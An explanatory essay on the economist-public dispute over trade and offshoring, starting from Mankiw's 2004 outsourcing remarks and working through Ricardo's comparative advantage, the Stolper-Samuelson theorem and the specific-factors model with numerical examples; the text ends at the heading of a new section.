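# Why the public and economists disagree about trade, and when intuition about complex systems can be trusted

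## The dispute over trade and outsourcing

Economists and the public have long disagreed about foreign trade. Most economists hold that a country as a whole gains by buying abroad what foreigners supply more cheaply, even though some of its workers lose. Many people who have never studied economics doubt this, especially when people abroad do work their neighbours used to do. No one can observe a whole economy, so both sides need some way of reasoning about it. The public relies mostly on everyday judgement, while economists rely mostly on theory. Either approach can fail, and the record of trade policy offers considerable evidence about when each does.

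The disagreement became front-page news in the United States in February 2004. On Monday the 9th N. Gregory Mankiw, a Harvard economist, presented the annual report of the Council of Economic Advisers, the White House body he then chaired. Reporters asked him about companies that farm out work to low-wage countries. According to Andrews (2004), in *Democrats Criticize Bush Over Job Exports*, he called the practice "probably a plus for the economy in the long run" and said it made no economic difference whether foreign products came by ship or over a fibre-optic cable. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Supports Shift of Jobs Overseas* carried a pithier version, "Outsourcing is just a new way of doing international trade", along with an example. If America outsourced a few radiologists, Mankiw suggested, the next generation of doctors might train as surgeons or general practitioners instead, the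 country having learned that it had no comparative advantage in radiology. (A country has a comparative advantage in whatever it gives up less than others to produce.)

Both parties objected within two days. John Kerry, the front-runner for the Democratic presidential nomination, said the administration had destroyed three million jobs and now wanted to export more. Tom Daschle, who led the Democrats in the Senate, said the administration owed every worker in America an apology. Hillary Clinton introduced a resolution asking the Senate to oppose efforts to send American jobs overseas, as Fox News' *White House Under Fire for Outsourcing Proposal* described. Dennis Hastert, the Republican Speaker of the House, granted that Mankiw was a brilliant theorist but said "his theory fails a basic test of real economics", as Allen (2004) reported in the Washington Post. Donald Manzullo, a Republican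 congressman from Illinois, called for Mankiw's resignation, as Macmillan's *The Influence of International Labor Markets* recounts, but the White House kept him. In a speech on 17 February, *Remarks to the National Economists Club and Society of Government Economists*, Mankiw (2004) regretted his "injudiciously worded comments" but did not retract the economics. He concluded that economists and non-economists "speak very different languages".

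Some of the controversy came from a change of wording. Just after an example about a call centre in India, the Council of Economic Advisers' *Economic Report of the President* (2004) says that where a good or service costs less to produce abroad, "it makes more sense to import it" than to provide it at home. The Los Angeles Times headline turned this statement about buying things into one about moving jobs. On the day the headline appeared, the Joint Economic Committee Democrats' *Despite Huge Jobs Deficit, Bush Supports Shift of American Jobs Overseas* (2004) repeated it almost word for word. In *Exporting U.S. Jobs*, a speech on the Senate floor, Daschle (2004) said he had read the statement two or three times looking for a caveat and found none. The same chapter does contain a caveat of sorts two pages earlier, where it describes $12 billion of help over ten years for workers who lose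 their jobs to imports. Still, the connection to jobs was real. When a service that Americans used to provide is imported, those Americans no longer do that job, and the disputed sentence leaves this out.

Economists found little to dispute because little of it was new. Mankiw (2006), in *Outsourcing Redux*, an opinion piece drafted in March 2004 but not published for two years, traced the idea to Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* of 1776. Smith wrote that a prudent head of household does not make at home what costs less to buy, and that what is prudent for a family can hardly be foolish for a kingdom. Elwell (2005), in *Foreign Outsourcing*, a Congressional Research Service briefing, also treated outsourcing as having the same basic economic effects as other imports. Panagariya (2005), a trade economist testifying before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, said Mankiw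 was right. He explained that cheaper transport had once turned local goods into traded ones, and cheap data transmission was now doing the same for services. All three agreed that outsourcing is like other trade, but that leaves open how good trade is. Smith's household is a weak guide to that question, because when a family buys bread instead of baking it, usually no one in the family loses their only way to earn a living, as workers can when a country imports what they used to make.

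Twenty-two years later, the official view was much closer to that of Mankiw's critics. In the April 2026 edition of the same annual report, the White House's trade chapter, *Rebuilding America's International Trade Policy*, blames goods deficits and foreign trade practices for "undermining American production".

### The vocabulary of trade

An import is a good or service that people in one country buy from another, and an export is one that they sell to another. An American firm that pays a call centre in India is importing a service, and an American university that teaches a fee-paying student from Korea is exporting one. In the Council's account, exports are worth having because they pay for imports, much as people work so that they can buy things. Politicians who promote trade deals tend instead to present exports as the benefit and imports as what the country must accept in return.

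A tariff is a tax on imports, and a quota is a limit on how much of a good may be imported. Both protect domestic producers by making foreign goods more expensive or scarcer, and domestic buyers pay for the protection. Princeton economist Alan Blinder gives the example of American sugar quotas in *The Free-Trade Paradox*, reprinted by Majalla. Nearly every family pays a little more for sugar because of the quotas, but too little to get angry about, while firms in the beet-sugar industry might not survive without them.

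A country runs a trade deficit when it buys more from abroad than it sells. News reports often give the figure for goods alone. The American goods deficit averaged more than $100 billion a month in 2024 and had fallen below $90 billion by early 2026, according to administration figures in The Washington Times (2026). The foreign sellers have been paid, so the deficit is not an unpaid bill. Elwell explains that foreigners who earn dollars and do not spend them on American goods end up holding American assets such as bank deposits, shares, bonds or land, so a trade deficit comes with an equal inflow of capital. The drawback is that these assets give foreigners a claim on part of what the country will produce later.

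Offshoring means moving work once done at home to another country. In public debate, people usually call it outsourcing, although a firm also outsources when it hires a local accountant to run its payroll. Writers on the subject define it differently. GAO's *International Trade* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, applied the term to services that an organisation used to produce or buy at home and now buys from other countries. Elwell included parts for manufactured goods. Bhagwati, Panagariya and Srinivasan (2004), in *The Muddles over Outsourcing*, complained that critics used "outsourcing" for anything from online purchases of services to foreign investment by companies, and sometimes for all imports. People who define the word so differently can accept the same statistics and still disagree about how common outsourcing is.

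### Lay intuition and formal models

Lay intuition about economics is the judgement about an effect that a person without economic training reaches without working through a formal model. A formal model is a set of explicit assumptions from which an economist derives effects by logic or calculation. In 2004, the lay intuition about outsourcing was roughly that when a job moved to India, the country it left had one job fewer and was poorer by that wage.

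Elwell's briefing makes an informal argument from two assumptions: the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, keeps total spending high enough for full employment, and foreigners do something with the dollars they earn. If both hold, imports change which jobs exist but leave the total number about the same. Anyone who disputes the conclusion can look for a faulty assumption. In February 2004 the first was an obvious candidate, because interest rates had fallen a long way and the number of payroll jobs was still 2.2 million below its January 2001 level. Elwell accepts that such periods can occur but expects good monetary policy to keep them short.

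Daschle's attack appealed to intuition. He told the Senate about Myra Bronstein, one of about twenty software testers at a company called Watchmark in Bellevue, Washington. One Friday the company told them that workers from India would arrive on Monday, and that anyone who refused to train them would lose severance pay. She was, Daschle said, "not an abstract concept on computer models". Hers is a single case, chosen for effect, but Daschle also made an argument that bears directly on the models. In the 1980s, he said, textile workers were told to retrain for the new economy. Many did, some of them in computing, and now the computing jobs were leaving too. If he was right about how common this was, moving displaced workers into other work takes longer and costs more than it does in the models.

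The speeches of that week show which arguments experienced politicians expected voters to accept, but they are not a sample of what ordinary people think. The speakers were professionals in an election year, and Kerry had himself voted for the North American Free Trade Agreement.

### The world that nobody observes

Any claim about the effect of trade compares what happened with a counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the policy or event in question. No one can observe the counterfactual. Watchmark, for example, moved its testing to India. If it had been unable to do so, it might have kept its testers, dismissed them anyway in the slump after the dot-com boom, or gone out of business, eliminating everyone else's job too. People who rely on intuition also assume a counterfactual, usually without saying so, in which the job would have stayed.

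In 2004 it was unclear even whether employment had risen or fallen since January 2001. The government's survey of businesses showed a loss of 2.2 million jobs, while its survey of households showed a gain of 776,000. Mankiw told his audience of economists that the gap was a puzzle. Differences in coverage, such as whether the self-employed are counted, explained only part of it.

Farm work fell from almost 20 per cent of American employment in 1940 to about 2 per cent. He also told them that the country would be far poorer if policy had kept the share at 20 per cent. Few would disagree with this counterfactual, but it describes an America that never existed, so the support for it comes from reasoning about what the farmers' grandchildren did instead.

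Researchers therefore look for a stand-in, and the simplest is the country's own past. One study that the Council cites followed 133 countries from 1950 to 1998 and found that income per head grew about half a percentage point a year faster after they had opened to trade than before. But governments that open their borders usually change other policies at the same time. The Council gives the difficulty of separating trade from those policies as one reason why economists have argued over the link between trade and growth.

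### One market and the whole economy

A second source of disagreement is how far beyond the affected market a person looks. A hypothetical factory employs 500 people and sells a million shirts a year at $30 each. Foreign shirts of the same quality arrive at $20, and the factory closes. Someone who studies only the market for shirts sees cheaper shirts and 500 lost jobs.

Shoppers used to spend $30 million a year on shirts and now spend $20 million, so they have $10 million left for other things, such as restaurant meals and dentistry, and that spending supports work in those trades. The $20 million that went abroad comes back when foreigners use their dollars to buy American exports. If they buy American assets instead, the effect is less direct. According to Elwell, the inflow of savings pushes down interest rates, and cheaper loans stimulate house-building and purchases of cars and other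 durable goods. In a simplified case where the whole price of a shirt paid for work in the factory, and all 500 people find other work of equal value, they now produce $30 million of other things. The country exports $20 million of these to pay for the shirts, which leaves it with the same million shirts as before and an extra $10 million of other things.

Economists call this second kind of analysis general equilibrium. It lets all prices, wages and jobs adjust to a change, while the narrower analysis lets only the first market adjust. It is more complete, but its result depends on whether the 500 workers find new jobs. If none of them ever works again, the country loses $30 million of output a year to save $10 million on shirts, leaving it $20 million worse off. It breaks even if a third of them stay idle for good. Elwell notes that the new jobs need not go to the people who lost the old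 ones. Blinder describes a 55-year-old steelworker in Ohio who takes no comfort from openings in aircraft manufacturing in Seattle, and whose "transition", as economists call it, may last the rest of his working life.

### Four questions in one quarrel

The politicians and economists who argued about trade in 2004 mixed together four questions that are easier to answer separately: whether trade raises or lowers a given outcome, by how much, who gains and who loses, and whether the result is worth having. The first three have factual answers, though these may be hard to find. The answer to the fourth also depends on values.

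A claim about the direction of an effect has to specify the outcome. Mankiw was talking about the country's total real income, while Hastert was talking about the number of jobs. Economists call a rise in total real income an aggregate gain. Income can rise while employment stays flat, as Elwell's reasoning predicts, so the two men could each have been right about the outcome he was discussing. Neither remark, as the papers printed it, indicated how large the effect would be.

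In 2004 the Bureau of Labor Statistics began to count layoffs in which the work moved abroad. Elwell reports that these affected 3,000 to 5,000 workers a quarter, about 2 per cent of the layoffs in the series. Over the same year American employers cut 7.4 million jobs a quarter for all reasons and added about 7.8 million. The series covered only mass layoffs, so it could easily miss a firm that let twenty testers go, and it would miss one that stopped hiring at home. Yet ten times the official figure would still have been under 1 per cent of ordinary job losses. The gains that economists cited were modest too. Mankiw quoted an estimate from the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of a consulting firm, that each dollar spent on outsourcing brought the United States back about $1.12. Such an estimate depends on an assumption about how soon displaced workers find new jobs, and the factory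 example suggests how much that assumption can change the result.

The third question concerns the distributional effect, the change in how the nation's income is divided. Here the critics had the stronger argument. Bronstein's loss was real regardless of what happened to total income. The standard reply is that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, but Blinder, who favours free trade, says that American governments have never come close to doing this, and that the main programme for displaced workers is underfunded and reaches few of them.

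Part of the dispute is about values. In the Congressional Record (2004), Senator Tom Harkin of Iowa asks whether efficiency is all there is to a human being and objects to an economics that counts people as cogs in a wheel. An economist can reply that cheaper goods also help people, including the poor, but Harkin's objection was not a factual error. Blinder takes the point further than most economists. Economics treats work as a burden people bear in order to consume. If people care at least as much about their jobs as about what they can buy, he argues, the usual case for free trade no longer holds, and its defenders would have to show instead that trade moves people into better work.

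Other objections mix questions of fact and value. Senator Richard Durbin of Illinois told the Senate that soldiers in Iraq would wait a year for 8,400 sets of armoured vehicle doors because only one American plant still made the steel. Whether imports had closed the other plants is a factual question that depends on what would have happened without the imports. How much income a country should give up each year to keep a second plant open is a question of value. A trade model can be used to estimate the cost of keeping the plant open, but not to decide whether the country should accept that cost.

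## The comparative-advantage argument, step by step

When Mankiw suggested that America might have no comparative advantage in radiology, he was using an argument nearly two centuries old. David Ricardo, a London stockbroker turned economist, published it in 1817 in *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, whose seventh chapter is online as Econlib's *On Foreign Trade*. Adam Smith had advised buying whatever foreigners make more cheaply, but that left the worrying case of a country whose neighbours can make everything with less labour. In Ricardo's example, England is in that position and still gains from trade.

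In *Essays on Some Unsettled Questions of Political Economy* (Econlib), John Stuart Mill credited Ricardo with making the study of foreign trade precise. According to Mill, earlier writers had valued trade mainly as an outlet for surplus produce or a source of profit on capital. Ricardo looked instead at how many goods a country gets for a given amount of work.

### Ricardo's four numbers

In the example, England needs 100 workers for a year to make one unit of cloth and 120 to make one unit of wine. Portugal needs 90 for a unit of cloth and 80 for a unit of wine. Portugal has an absolute advantage in both goods, meaning it can make either with fewer resources than England can.

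Trade depends on opportunity cost, which is how much of one good a country gives up to make one more unit of the other. The 120 English workers who make a unit of wine could have made 1.2 units of cloth, while the 80 Portuguese workers who make a unit of wine could have made only 0.89. Wine therefore has a lower opportunity cost in Portugal. Making a unit of cloth means giving up 0.83 units of wine in England and 1.125 in Portugal, so cloth has a lower opportunity cost in England. Each country has a comparative advantage in the good for which its opportunity cost is lower. A country can be worse than its neighbour at making both goods, but it cannot have the higher opportunity cost for both, because its opportunity cost for one good is the reciprocal of its opportunity cost for the other.

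Suppose the two countries exchange one unit of English cloth for one unit of Portuguese wine. England uses 100 workers to make the cloth and receives wine that would have taken it 120, saving 20 workers. Portugal uses 80 workers to make the wine and receives cloth that would have taken it 90, saving 10. *The true meaning of David Ricardo's four magic numbers* (Maneschi, 2004) shows that each country's gain is the difference between two of Ricardo's numbers.

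The saved workers can make more goods. Suppose England has 220 workers and Portugal 170, just enough for each country to make one unit of each good without trade. If each then makes only the good in which it has a comparative advantage and they trade one unit for one, they end up with the following:

| | Cloth | Wine |
|---|---|---|
| England without trade | 1 | 1 |
| England with trade | 1.2 | 1 |
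| Portugal without trade | 1 | 1 |
| Portugal with trade | 1 | 1.125 |

Nobody has worked harder or invented anything, and each country has everything it had before and something extra.

One-for-one is only one of the possible prices. England will give up to 1.2 units of cloth for a unit of wine, since making the wine itself would take as much labour as making that much cloth. Portugal, by the same reasoning, will accept anything above 0.89. Both countries gain at any price in between, and the price determines how they share the gain. At 1.1 units of cloth per unit of wine, England saves 10 workers on each unit of wine it buys, and Portugal saves 19 on the cloth it gets in return. At 0.95, England saves 25 and Portugal 5.5. The price depends on how much of each good people want as well as on the labour figures.

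The same logic applies to individuals. In a footnote at the end of the Econlib text, Ricardo describes two men who can both make shoes and hats. One is better at both, by a fifth in hats and a third in shoes. If the slower man can make 15 hats or 15 pairs of shoes in a given time, the faster one can make 18 hats or 20 pairs. The faster man gives up 1.11 pairs of shoes for each hat he makes, while the slower man gives up only one, so the slower man should make the hats.

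Historians of economics disagree about what Ricardo meant his four numbers to show. For most of two centuries, economists took them to be the labour needed for a single unit of each good, such as a yard of cloth. Morales Meoqui (2023) recounts how three scholars, the first in 1930, pointed out that the numbers describe the labour needed to produce the whole amounts traded. The arithmetic above still holds after this correction, provided that a "unit" means the amount traded and output rises in proportion to labour. Morales Meoqui also argues that Ricardo never intended to prove comparative advantage, and wanted only to show that labour does not determine the relative value of goods made in different countries. He may be right, but the proof does not depend on what Ricardo intended.

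### From labour to wages

Merchants compare prices rather than amounts of labour. If labour is the only cost and transport is free, the price of a good is the number of workers it takes multiplied by their wage. If the English wage is 1, English cloth costs 100 and Portuguese cloth costs 90 times the Portuguese wage, so England can sell cloth only if Portuguese wages are more than 100/90, or 1.11, times English wages. English wine costs 120 and Portuguese wine costs 80 times the Portuguese wage, so Portugal can sell wine only if its wages are less than 120/80, or 1.5, times English wages.

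| Portuguese wage (English wage = 1) | Cloth: English price, Portuguese price | Wine: English price, Portuguese price | Who sells what |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 100, 90 | 120, 80 | Portugal sells both |
| 1.25 | 100, 112.5 | 120, 100 | England sells cloth, Portugal sells wine |
| 1.60 | 100, 144 | 120, 128 | England sells both |

The limits can be read as limits on relative wages. A Portuguese worker produces 1.11 times as much cloth as an English worker and 1.5 times as much wine, so Portuguese pay must be between 1.11 and 1.5 times English pay. The one-for-one exchange corresponds to a wage ratio of 1.25. Morales Meoqui attributes the difference in costs to unequal rates of profit rather than wages, but reaches the same proportions. He estimates that the Portuguese cloth would have cost £50.625 and the English cloth £45, a ratio of 112.5 to 100.

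In Ricardo's account, flows of gold push wages into this range. If Portugal undersold England in both goods, the English would have to pay in gold, which would raise prices and wages in Portugal and lower them in England until English cloth was cheaper than Portuguese cloth. He works through a similar case in which cloth sells for £45 in England and £50 in Portugal, and an English invention makes Portuguese wine no longer worth importing. English merchants keep shipping cloth to Portugal and bring home gold. The gold raises the price of cloth in England to £46 or £47, and its loss lowers the price in Portugal to £48 or £49. The cloth trade then stops because the price difference no longer covers the merchants' costs. Today this adjustment happens mostly through exchange rates. When a country sells much more than it buys, its currency tends to rise, which raises its wages in foreign currency.

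The wage limits give reason to doubt two common fears about trade. A highly productive country could undersell everyone in everything only while its wages failed to reflect its productivity, as in the first row of the table, and its sales would push those wages up. Low wages abroad need not ruin well-paid workers at home either. In the middle row, Portuguese workers earn 25 per cent more than the English workers whose cloth they buy. A year's Portuguese pay buys as much wine as before trade and 12.5 per cent more cloth, while a year's English pay buys as much cloth as before and 20 per cent more wine.

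Sir James Goldsmith, a financier, voiced the second fear in his 1990s bestseller *The Trap*. He argued that Ricardo's ideas no longer held because so many countries now paid much lower wages than the West. The trade economist Paul Krugman (1996), in *Ricardo's difficult idea*, replied that teachers use the model to show that trade can benefit both sides whatever the difference in wages. He did not claim that low-wage competition never causes problems. Goldsmith had also asked what would happen if people in Vietnam became as productive as Western workers while still working for low pay. Krugman answered that their wages would then rise to Western levels, as Japanese wages had.

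Shirt workers in Bangladesh earn what Bangladeshi workers generally earn, which depends on productivity across the country and very little on productivity in their own factory. Krugman reports that some clothing factories there reached nearly half of American productivity but paid only about 10 per cent of American wages. Productivity in Bangladeshi manufacturing as a whole was only about 5 per cent of the American level. At those wages, the labour in a shirt from one of the more productive factories costs about a fifth of what it costs in America, while the labour in an average Bangladeshi manufactured product costs about twice as much. Bangladesh can therefore undersell America in shirts but not in most other goods.

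### The same argument for an offshored task

In a hypothetical example from services, American programmers take 10 hours to test a program and 20 hours to design one. Indian programmers, with less experience and worse equipment, take 20 hours to test a program and 100 to design one. Americans are faster at both, but in the time they take to test a program, they could have designed half of one. Indians could have designed only a fifth of a program in the time they take to test one, so India has the comparative advantage in testing.

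If American programmers earn $40 an hour, Indian programmers must earn between $8 and $20 an hour for each country to have something to sell. At $10, an Indian test costs $200 and an American one $400. America can pay for the Indian test by exporting a quarter of an $800 design, which takes 5 hours of work instead of the 10 it would spend on the test, so it saves 5 hours. India spends 20 hours on the test and gets design work that would have taken it 25 hours, so it also saves 5.

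As with the shirt factory, the American saving depends on the testers finding other work. Importing the test frees 10 hours of their time, but 5 of those hours must go into making something to pay India. If they find work for only half the freed time, the country just breaks even. The proof assumes that they find equally valuable work for all 10 hours, and Myra Bronstein and her colleagues at Watchmark had reason to question that assumption.

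Critics of offshoring have attacked another of Ricardo's assumptions, that capital stays at home. He acknowledged that if it did not, English capitalists and consumers in both countries would gain from moving England's cloth-making capital and labour to Portugal and making both goods there. He thought owners kept their capital at home because they feared losing control of it and were reluctant to live under foreign laws, feelings "which I should be sorry to see weakened". In January 2004 Senator Charles Schumer and the economist Paul Craig Roberts argued in the New York Times that these barriers had fallen, and that some countries would therefore win from trade while others lost.

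Bhagwati and colleagues reply with a model in which workers can move. In a year, a worker in country A can make 8 units of one good or 4 of another, and a worker in country B can make 2 of either. Wages are higher in A, so some of B's workers move there. The opportunity costs of those who remain have not changed, and B still does better with trade than without it. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks mobile capital or labour makes it wise to stop trading, but a weaker one to Schumer and Roberts's worry that a country can lose when production moves away. Bhagwati and colleagues concede in a footnote that for a country large enough to affect world prices, free trade with such movement may be better or worse than free trade without it.

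### Trade in tasks

Ricardo's countries exchange finished products, whereas an American company that sends its bookkeeping to India is buying one step in making its product. Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg model this kind of trade in *Trading Tasks* (2006). They calculate that imports made up 7 per cent of the parts and materials used by American goods producers in 1972 and 18 per cent in 2000. These figures leave out most offshored office work, which is hard to measure. A commentator on another of their papers, *The Rise of Offshoring*, accepted their approach but pointed out that all the evidence on the scale of offshoring was indirect.

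In the model, making any product requires many tasks, some done by low-skilled workers and some by high-skilled ones. Tasks differ in how hard they are to do from a distance. A firm compares the wage at home, *w*, with the foreign wage, *w\**, multiplied by the extra labour that distance makes necessary. It moves the easiest tasks first and stops at the task, labelled *I*, for which the two costs are equal:

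*w* = *β t*(*I*) *w\**

Here *t*(*I*) measures how hard that task is to do remotely, and *β* is the general cost of working at a distance, which falls as communications improve. Whether a subsidiary or an independent contractor employs the foreign workers makes no difference.

Competition from abroad therefore affects particular tasks, often in many industries at once, and seldom a whole industry such as English winemaking. When sending tasks abroad gets cheaper, a firm's costs can also fall much as they would if its low-skilled workers had become more productive, which would surprise most people. For example, a product might take ten low-skilled tasks that each cost $20 at home and would cost $10, $12, $14 and so on up to $28 abroad. The firm sends five of them abroad and pays $170 in all instead of $200. Then better communications cut the foreign costs by a tenth. The firm saves $2.20 by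 moving two more tasks, but most of the benefit is the $7 it saves on the five that were already abroad.

Grossman and Rossi-Hansberg call this the productivity effect. Firms that use a lot of low-skilled labour save the most, so they expand and bid up low-skilled wages. Two other effects usually push those wages down. Goods that need a lot of low-skilled labour may become cheaper, which tends to reduce the pay of the people who make them, and workers whose tasks have moved need new ones, which can also lower wages.

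The net effect on low-skilled wages depends on the economy. In a small country that makes both of the model's products and has no influence on world prices, only the productivity effect operates, so low-skilled wages must rise. The paper presents this case as a teaching device, not a realistic account of any country. In a large country, low-skilled wages can go either way. In a country that makes only one product, offshoring the first tasks always lowers low-skilled wages, because firms have no tasks already abroad to save money on. Later offshoring can raise them, provided many tasks have already moved, the remaining ones are much harder to move, and firms can easily substitute low-skilled work for high-skilled work.

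So offshoring may raise the pay of workers whose kind of job is moving abroad, a possibility that lay intuition leaves out. But the paper does not measure the three effects, and its wage results assume that displaced workers find new jobs. Kohler and Wrona, in *Trade in tasks*, examined a less favourable case, where the economy cannot absorb these workers just by making more of the products that use their labour. They still found conditions under which offshoring benefits all workers, and extended the analysis to a labour market with unemployment.

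### Why intelligent people reject the argument

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam once challenged the economist Paul Samuelson to name a proposition in the social sciences that was both true and non-trivial. According to Morales Meoqui, Samuelson answered about thirty years later with comparative advantage. He wrote that its logic needed no defence before a mathematician, and that it was not trivial, since many intelligent people had never been able to grasp or believe it.

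In his essay, Krugman tries to explain why such people have trouble with the argument. He thinks some attack free trade because it looks daring to challenge what economists revere, and others dislike thinking in mathematical models. His most useful explanation is that an economist can explain Ricardo's argument in ten minutes only to listeners who already accept three assumptions that someone outside the field has no reason to make.

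The first is that a national labour market sets wages. Economists assume that workers can move between industries, so pay in one industry depends mostly on what similar workers earn in others. Non-economists, Krugman says, think of steelworkers and textile workers as separate groups whose wages depend on their own industry. If Xerox raises its productivity by 20 per cent, they expect it to raise pay by 20 per cent. The claim that English workers gain by moving from wine to cloth means little to them, because they don't imagine winemakers changing industries.

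The second assumption is that trade does not determine total employment. Ricardo would have said that an economy returns to full employment by itself in the long run. Modern economists, like Elwell, tend to rely on the central bank to restore it. During the debate over the North American Free Trade Agreement, an audience member asked Krugman how the agreement would affect the number of American jobs, and he answered "none". A senior American trade negotiator on the same platform, who supported the agreement, lost his temper and said, "It's remarks like that which explain why people hate economists!" Both sides in politics argue over how trade affects jobs, so even its supporters rarely make the economists' case.

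The third is that a country's exports equal its imports, or at least that any imbalance is a separate question. Exports minus imports always equal savings minus investment, so a lasting deficit reflects how much the country saves and how much others want to invest in it. Krugman says this identity is even less well known than comparative advantage.

Krugman's evidence is anecdotal, drawn from best-selling authors and from editors he had argued with, and some of his targets were easy ones. The writer Michael Lind had claimed that American productivity rose by more than 30 per cent between 1977 and 1992 while real wages fell by 13 per cent. If true, this would have undermined the claim that pay follows productivity. Krugman shows that the first figure covered only manufacturing, and that the second covered only production workers and left out their benefits. For business as a whole, productivity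 had risen by 13 per cent and average compensation by 2 per cent, and he attributes the remaining gap to different price indexes. Morales Meoqui objects to the essay's condescension, especially its comparison of sceptics with people who reject evolution. Krugman also defends all three assumptions as good approximations, but an approximation can be poor in a particular year or town, so someone who doubts during a slump that displaced workers will find jobs may still understand the model.

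Still, his account helps show where everyday reasoning departs from the proof. An English winemaker who sees Portuguese wine on sale for less correctly concludes that Portugal can undersell him. He can treat wages as fixed because his vineyard is too small to affect the national wage. The mistake is to extend the same comparison to every industry at once while still holding wages fixed. This is the first row of the wage table, where Portugal sells everything and England pays in gold forever. The winemaker compares 120 English workers with 80 Portuguese ones, which correctly shows who has the better vineyards. To find out what England should make, he would have to compare the 120 workers with the 100 who could be making cloth, but he doesn't need that second number to run his business.

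### What the theorem proves and what it leaves open

The theorem compares free trade with autarky, meaning no trade at all. Under the theorem's assumptions, a country can do at least as well with trade as without it, because it can still make everything for itself and the chance to trade only adds to its options. It does better whenever the world price differs from its own opportunity cost.

This does not mean that every person gains. Ricardo's England has one kind of worker, equally able to make cloth or wine, so the example cannot include workers who lose. When people differ in skills or property, some can lose even as the total rises. Ricardo wrote in the same chapter that importing cheaper food would lower wages and raise profits. The theorem also does not cover how long the change takes. It compares a country before trade with the same country after everyone has settled into new work,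 and the retrained textile workers in Daschle's speech were still in the transition.

The theorem also doesn't show that each further step towards open trade helps. Bhagwati and colleagues, who strongly favour free trade, list several exceptions. A large country can gain more from a moderate tariff than from free trade, because buying less lowers the price it pays. If England could lower the price of wine from 1 unit of cloth to 0.95, it would save 25 workers on each unit instead of 20, though on fewer units. Few economists recommend this, since Portugal could retaliate. Offshoring can also reduce a large country's income if it makes the country's exports cheaper to produce and the extra supply lowers their price. And where costs fall as an industry grows, a country can specialise in the wrong industry and end up worse off than without trade, so even the basic theorem fails. Bhagwati and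 colleagues doubt, however, that governments could identify the right industries.

Progress abroad can also do harm. Samuelson made this point in 2004, during the outsourcing dispute, and Ricardo's numbers can illustrate it. Suppose Portugal learns to make a unit of cloth with 67 workers instead of 90. A unit of wine then costs about 1.2 units of cloth in Portugal, the same as in England, so the two countries have no reason to trade. England loses its saving of 20 workers and is back where it would have been without trade. A tariff would not restore the saving.

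## What trade models say about losers and about the size of the gains

Ricardo's model of trade has only one kind of worker, but later economists have built models with several. In many of these, trade leaves some people permanently worse off, even if everyone who loses a job finds another. Several popular objections to trade follow directly from these models.

### Cheap imports and low-skilled pay

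In the 1930s most trade economists rejected the popular belief that competition from cheap foreign labour lowers American wages. Gottfried Haberler listed it among arguments that "do not merit serious discussion". He accepted that small groups with specialised skills could lose, but thought the working class as a whole had nothing to fear in the long run. Stolper and Samuelson (1941), in *Protection and Real Wages*, found "a grain of truth" in the belief. In their model, opening to trade lowers the real income of whichever resource a country has relatively little of, and in a rich country that could well be labour.

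They wrote about labour and capital, but the logic is easier to follow with two kinds of labour. Suppose a car takes 1 hour of low-skilled work and 2 hours of skilled work, while an outfit of clothing takes 2 hours of low-skilled work and 1 of skilled. Both sell for 30, and competition keeps each price equal to the cost of the labour. If *w* is the low-skilled wage and *s* the skilled wage, then:

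*w* + 2*s* = 30 for a car

2*w* + *s* = 30 for an outfit

Both wages must be 10. Now imports cut the price of an outfit from 30 to 27, while a car still sells for 30. The only wages that fit both prices are 8 for low-skilled work and 11 for skilled work. A 10 per cent fall in the price of clothing has cut the low-skilled wage by 20 per cent.

The wage falls by more than the price because the two industries compete for the same workers. If skilled pay stayed at 10, a low-skilled wage of 8.50 would bring the cost of an outfit down to 27. But cheaper low-skilled labour also makes cars more profitable, so car firms expand and bid up skilled pay. That raises the cost of clothing, so the low-skilled wage has to fall further, to 8.

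Even with cheaper clothing, low-skilled workers lose whatever they spend their money on, because an hour of their work now buys 20 per cent less of a car and 11 per cent less of an outfit. Earlier economists had thought that nobody could tell whether these workers lost without knowing what they bought.

In the paper, firms can also change their mix of labour and capital. This leads to an odd result, which also holds for low-skilled and skilled workers. Suppose clothing firms start with 60 low-skilled and 30 skilled workers, and car firms with 30 and 60. After the price of clothing falls, clothing firms shrink to 44 and 20, and car firms grow to 46 and 70. Both industries now use more low-skilled workers for each skilled one, even though the country has the same number of each as before. Each low-skilled worker therefore has fewer skilled workers to work with and adds less to output.

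Stolper and Samuelson admitted that adding a third kind of resource weakens the theorem, though adding more goods does not. Jones (2006), in an article also called *Protection and Real Wages*, reports that later attempts to extend it brought only qualified results. The theorem also requires the country to keep making some clothing. Once the last clothing firm closes, home wages no longer depend on the price of clothes, and any further fall in that price helps everyone who buys them.

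The theorem also doesn't fit some facts. It predicts that trade will lower skilled pay in poor countries, where skilled labour is scarce. But skilled workers have prospered there too, as Enterprise's *The Economist presents the Stolper-Samuelson theorem* points out, so something else must have been raising their pay. The theorem matters to the dispute between economists and the public mostly because it shows that the popular belief was not a simple mistake, since experts had dismissed it using models that left out the relevant possibility.

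### Workers tied to their industry

Stolper and Samuelson assume that workers can move freely between industries, but in the specific-factors model some workers cannot. Economists had accepted the second case well before 1941. One article that Stolper and Samuelson quote pointed out that a prohibitive tariff on raw silk would benefit American owners of mulberry land and any workers who knew only how to tend silkworms.

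Suppose half the cost of an outfit is the pay of tailors, who can only make clothes, and half the cost of a car is the pay of mechanics, who can only make cars. The rest of both costs is the pay of clerks, who can work in either industry. An outfit and a car each sell for 30 at first, and then the price of an outfit falls to 27. Some clerks move to car firms, and clerks' pay settles, say, 4 per cent lower. Clerks then get 14.40 per outfit instead of 15, which leaves 12.60 for the tailors, 16 per cent less than before. A car still sells for 30, so mechanics get 15.60 per car, 4 per cent more than before. Clerks can buy fewer cars but more clothes, so whether they gain depends on their tastes.

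The specific-factors model separates winners from losers by industry rather than by skill. In the Stolper–Samuelson example, a low-skilled car worker loses along with low-skilled clothing workers. In the specific-factors example, the car worker gains, and even a highly skilled tailor loses.

The view of wages that Krugman attributed to non-economists is roughly the specific-factors model, which is reasonable as long as people are tied to their line of work. Bhagwati and colleagues cite Lori Kletzer's study of American factory workers who lost their jobs between 1979 and 1999. About two-thirds had new jobs within two years, half of them at roughly their old pay or more and half with pay cuts of 15 per cent or more. So only about a third of the displaced workers found work within two years at roughly their old pay or better. The figures were much the same in industries that faced little import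 competition, which suggests that losing a factory job is costly whatever the cause.

### Who loses when services move abroad

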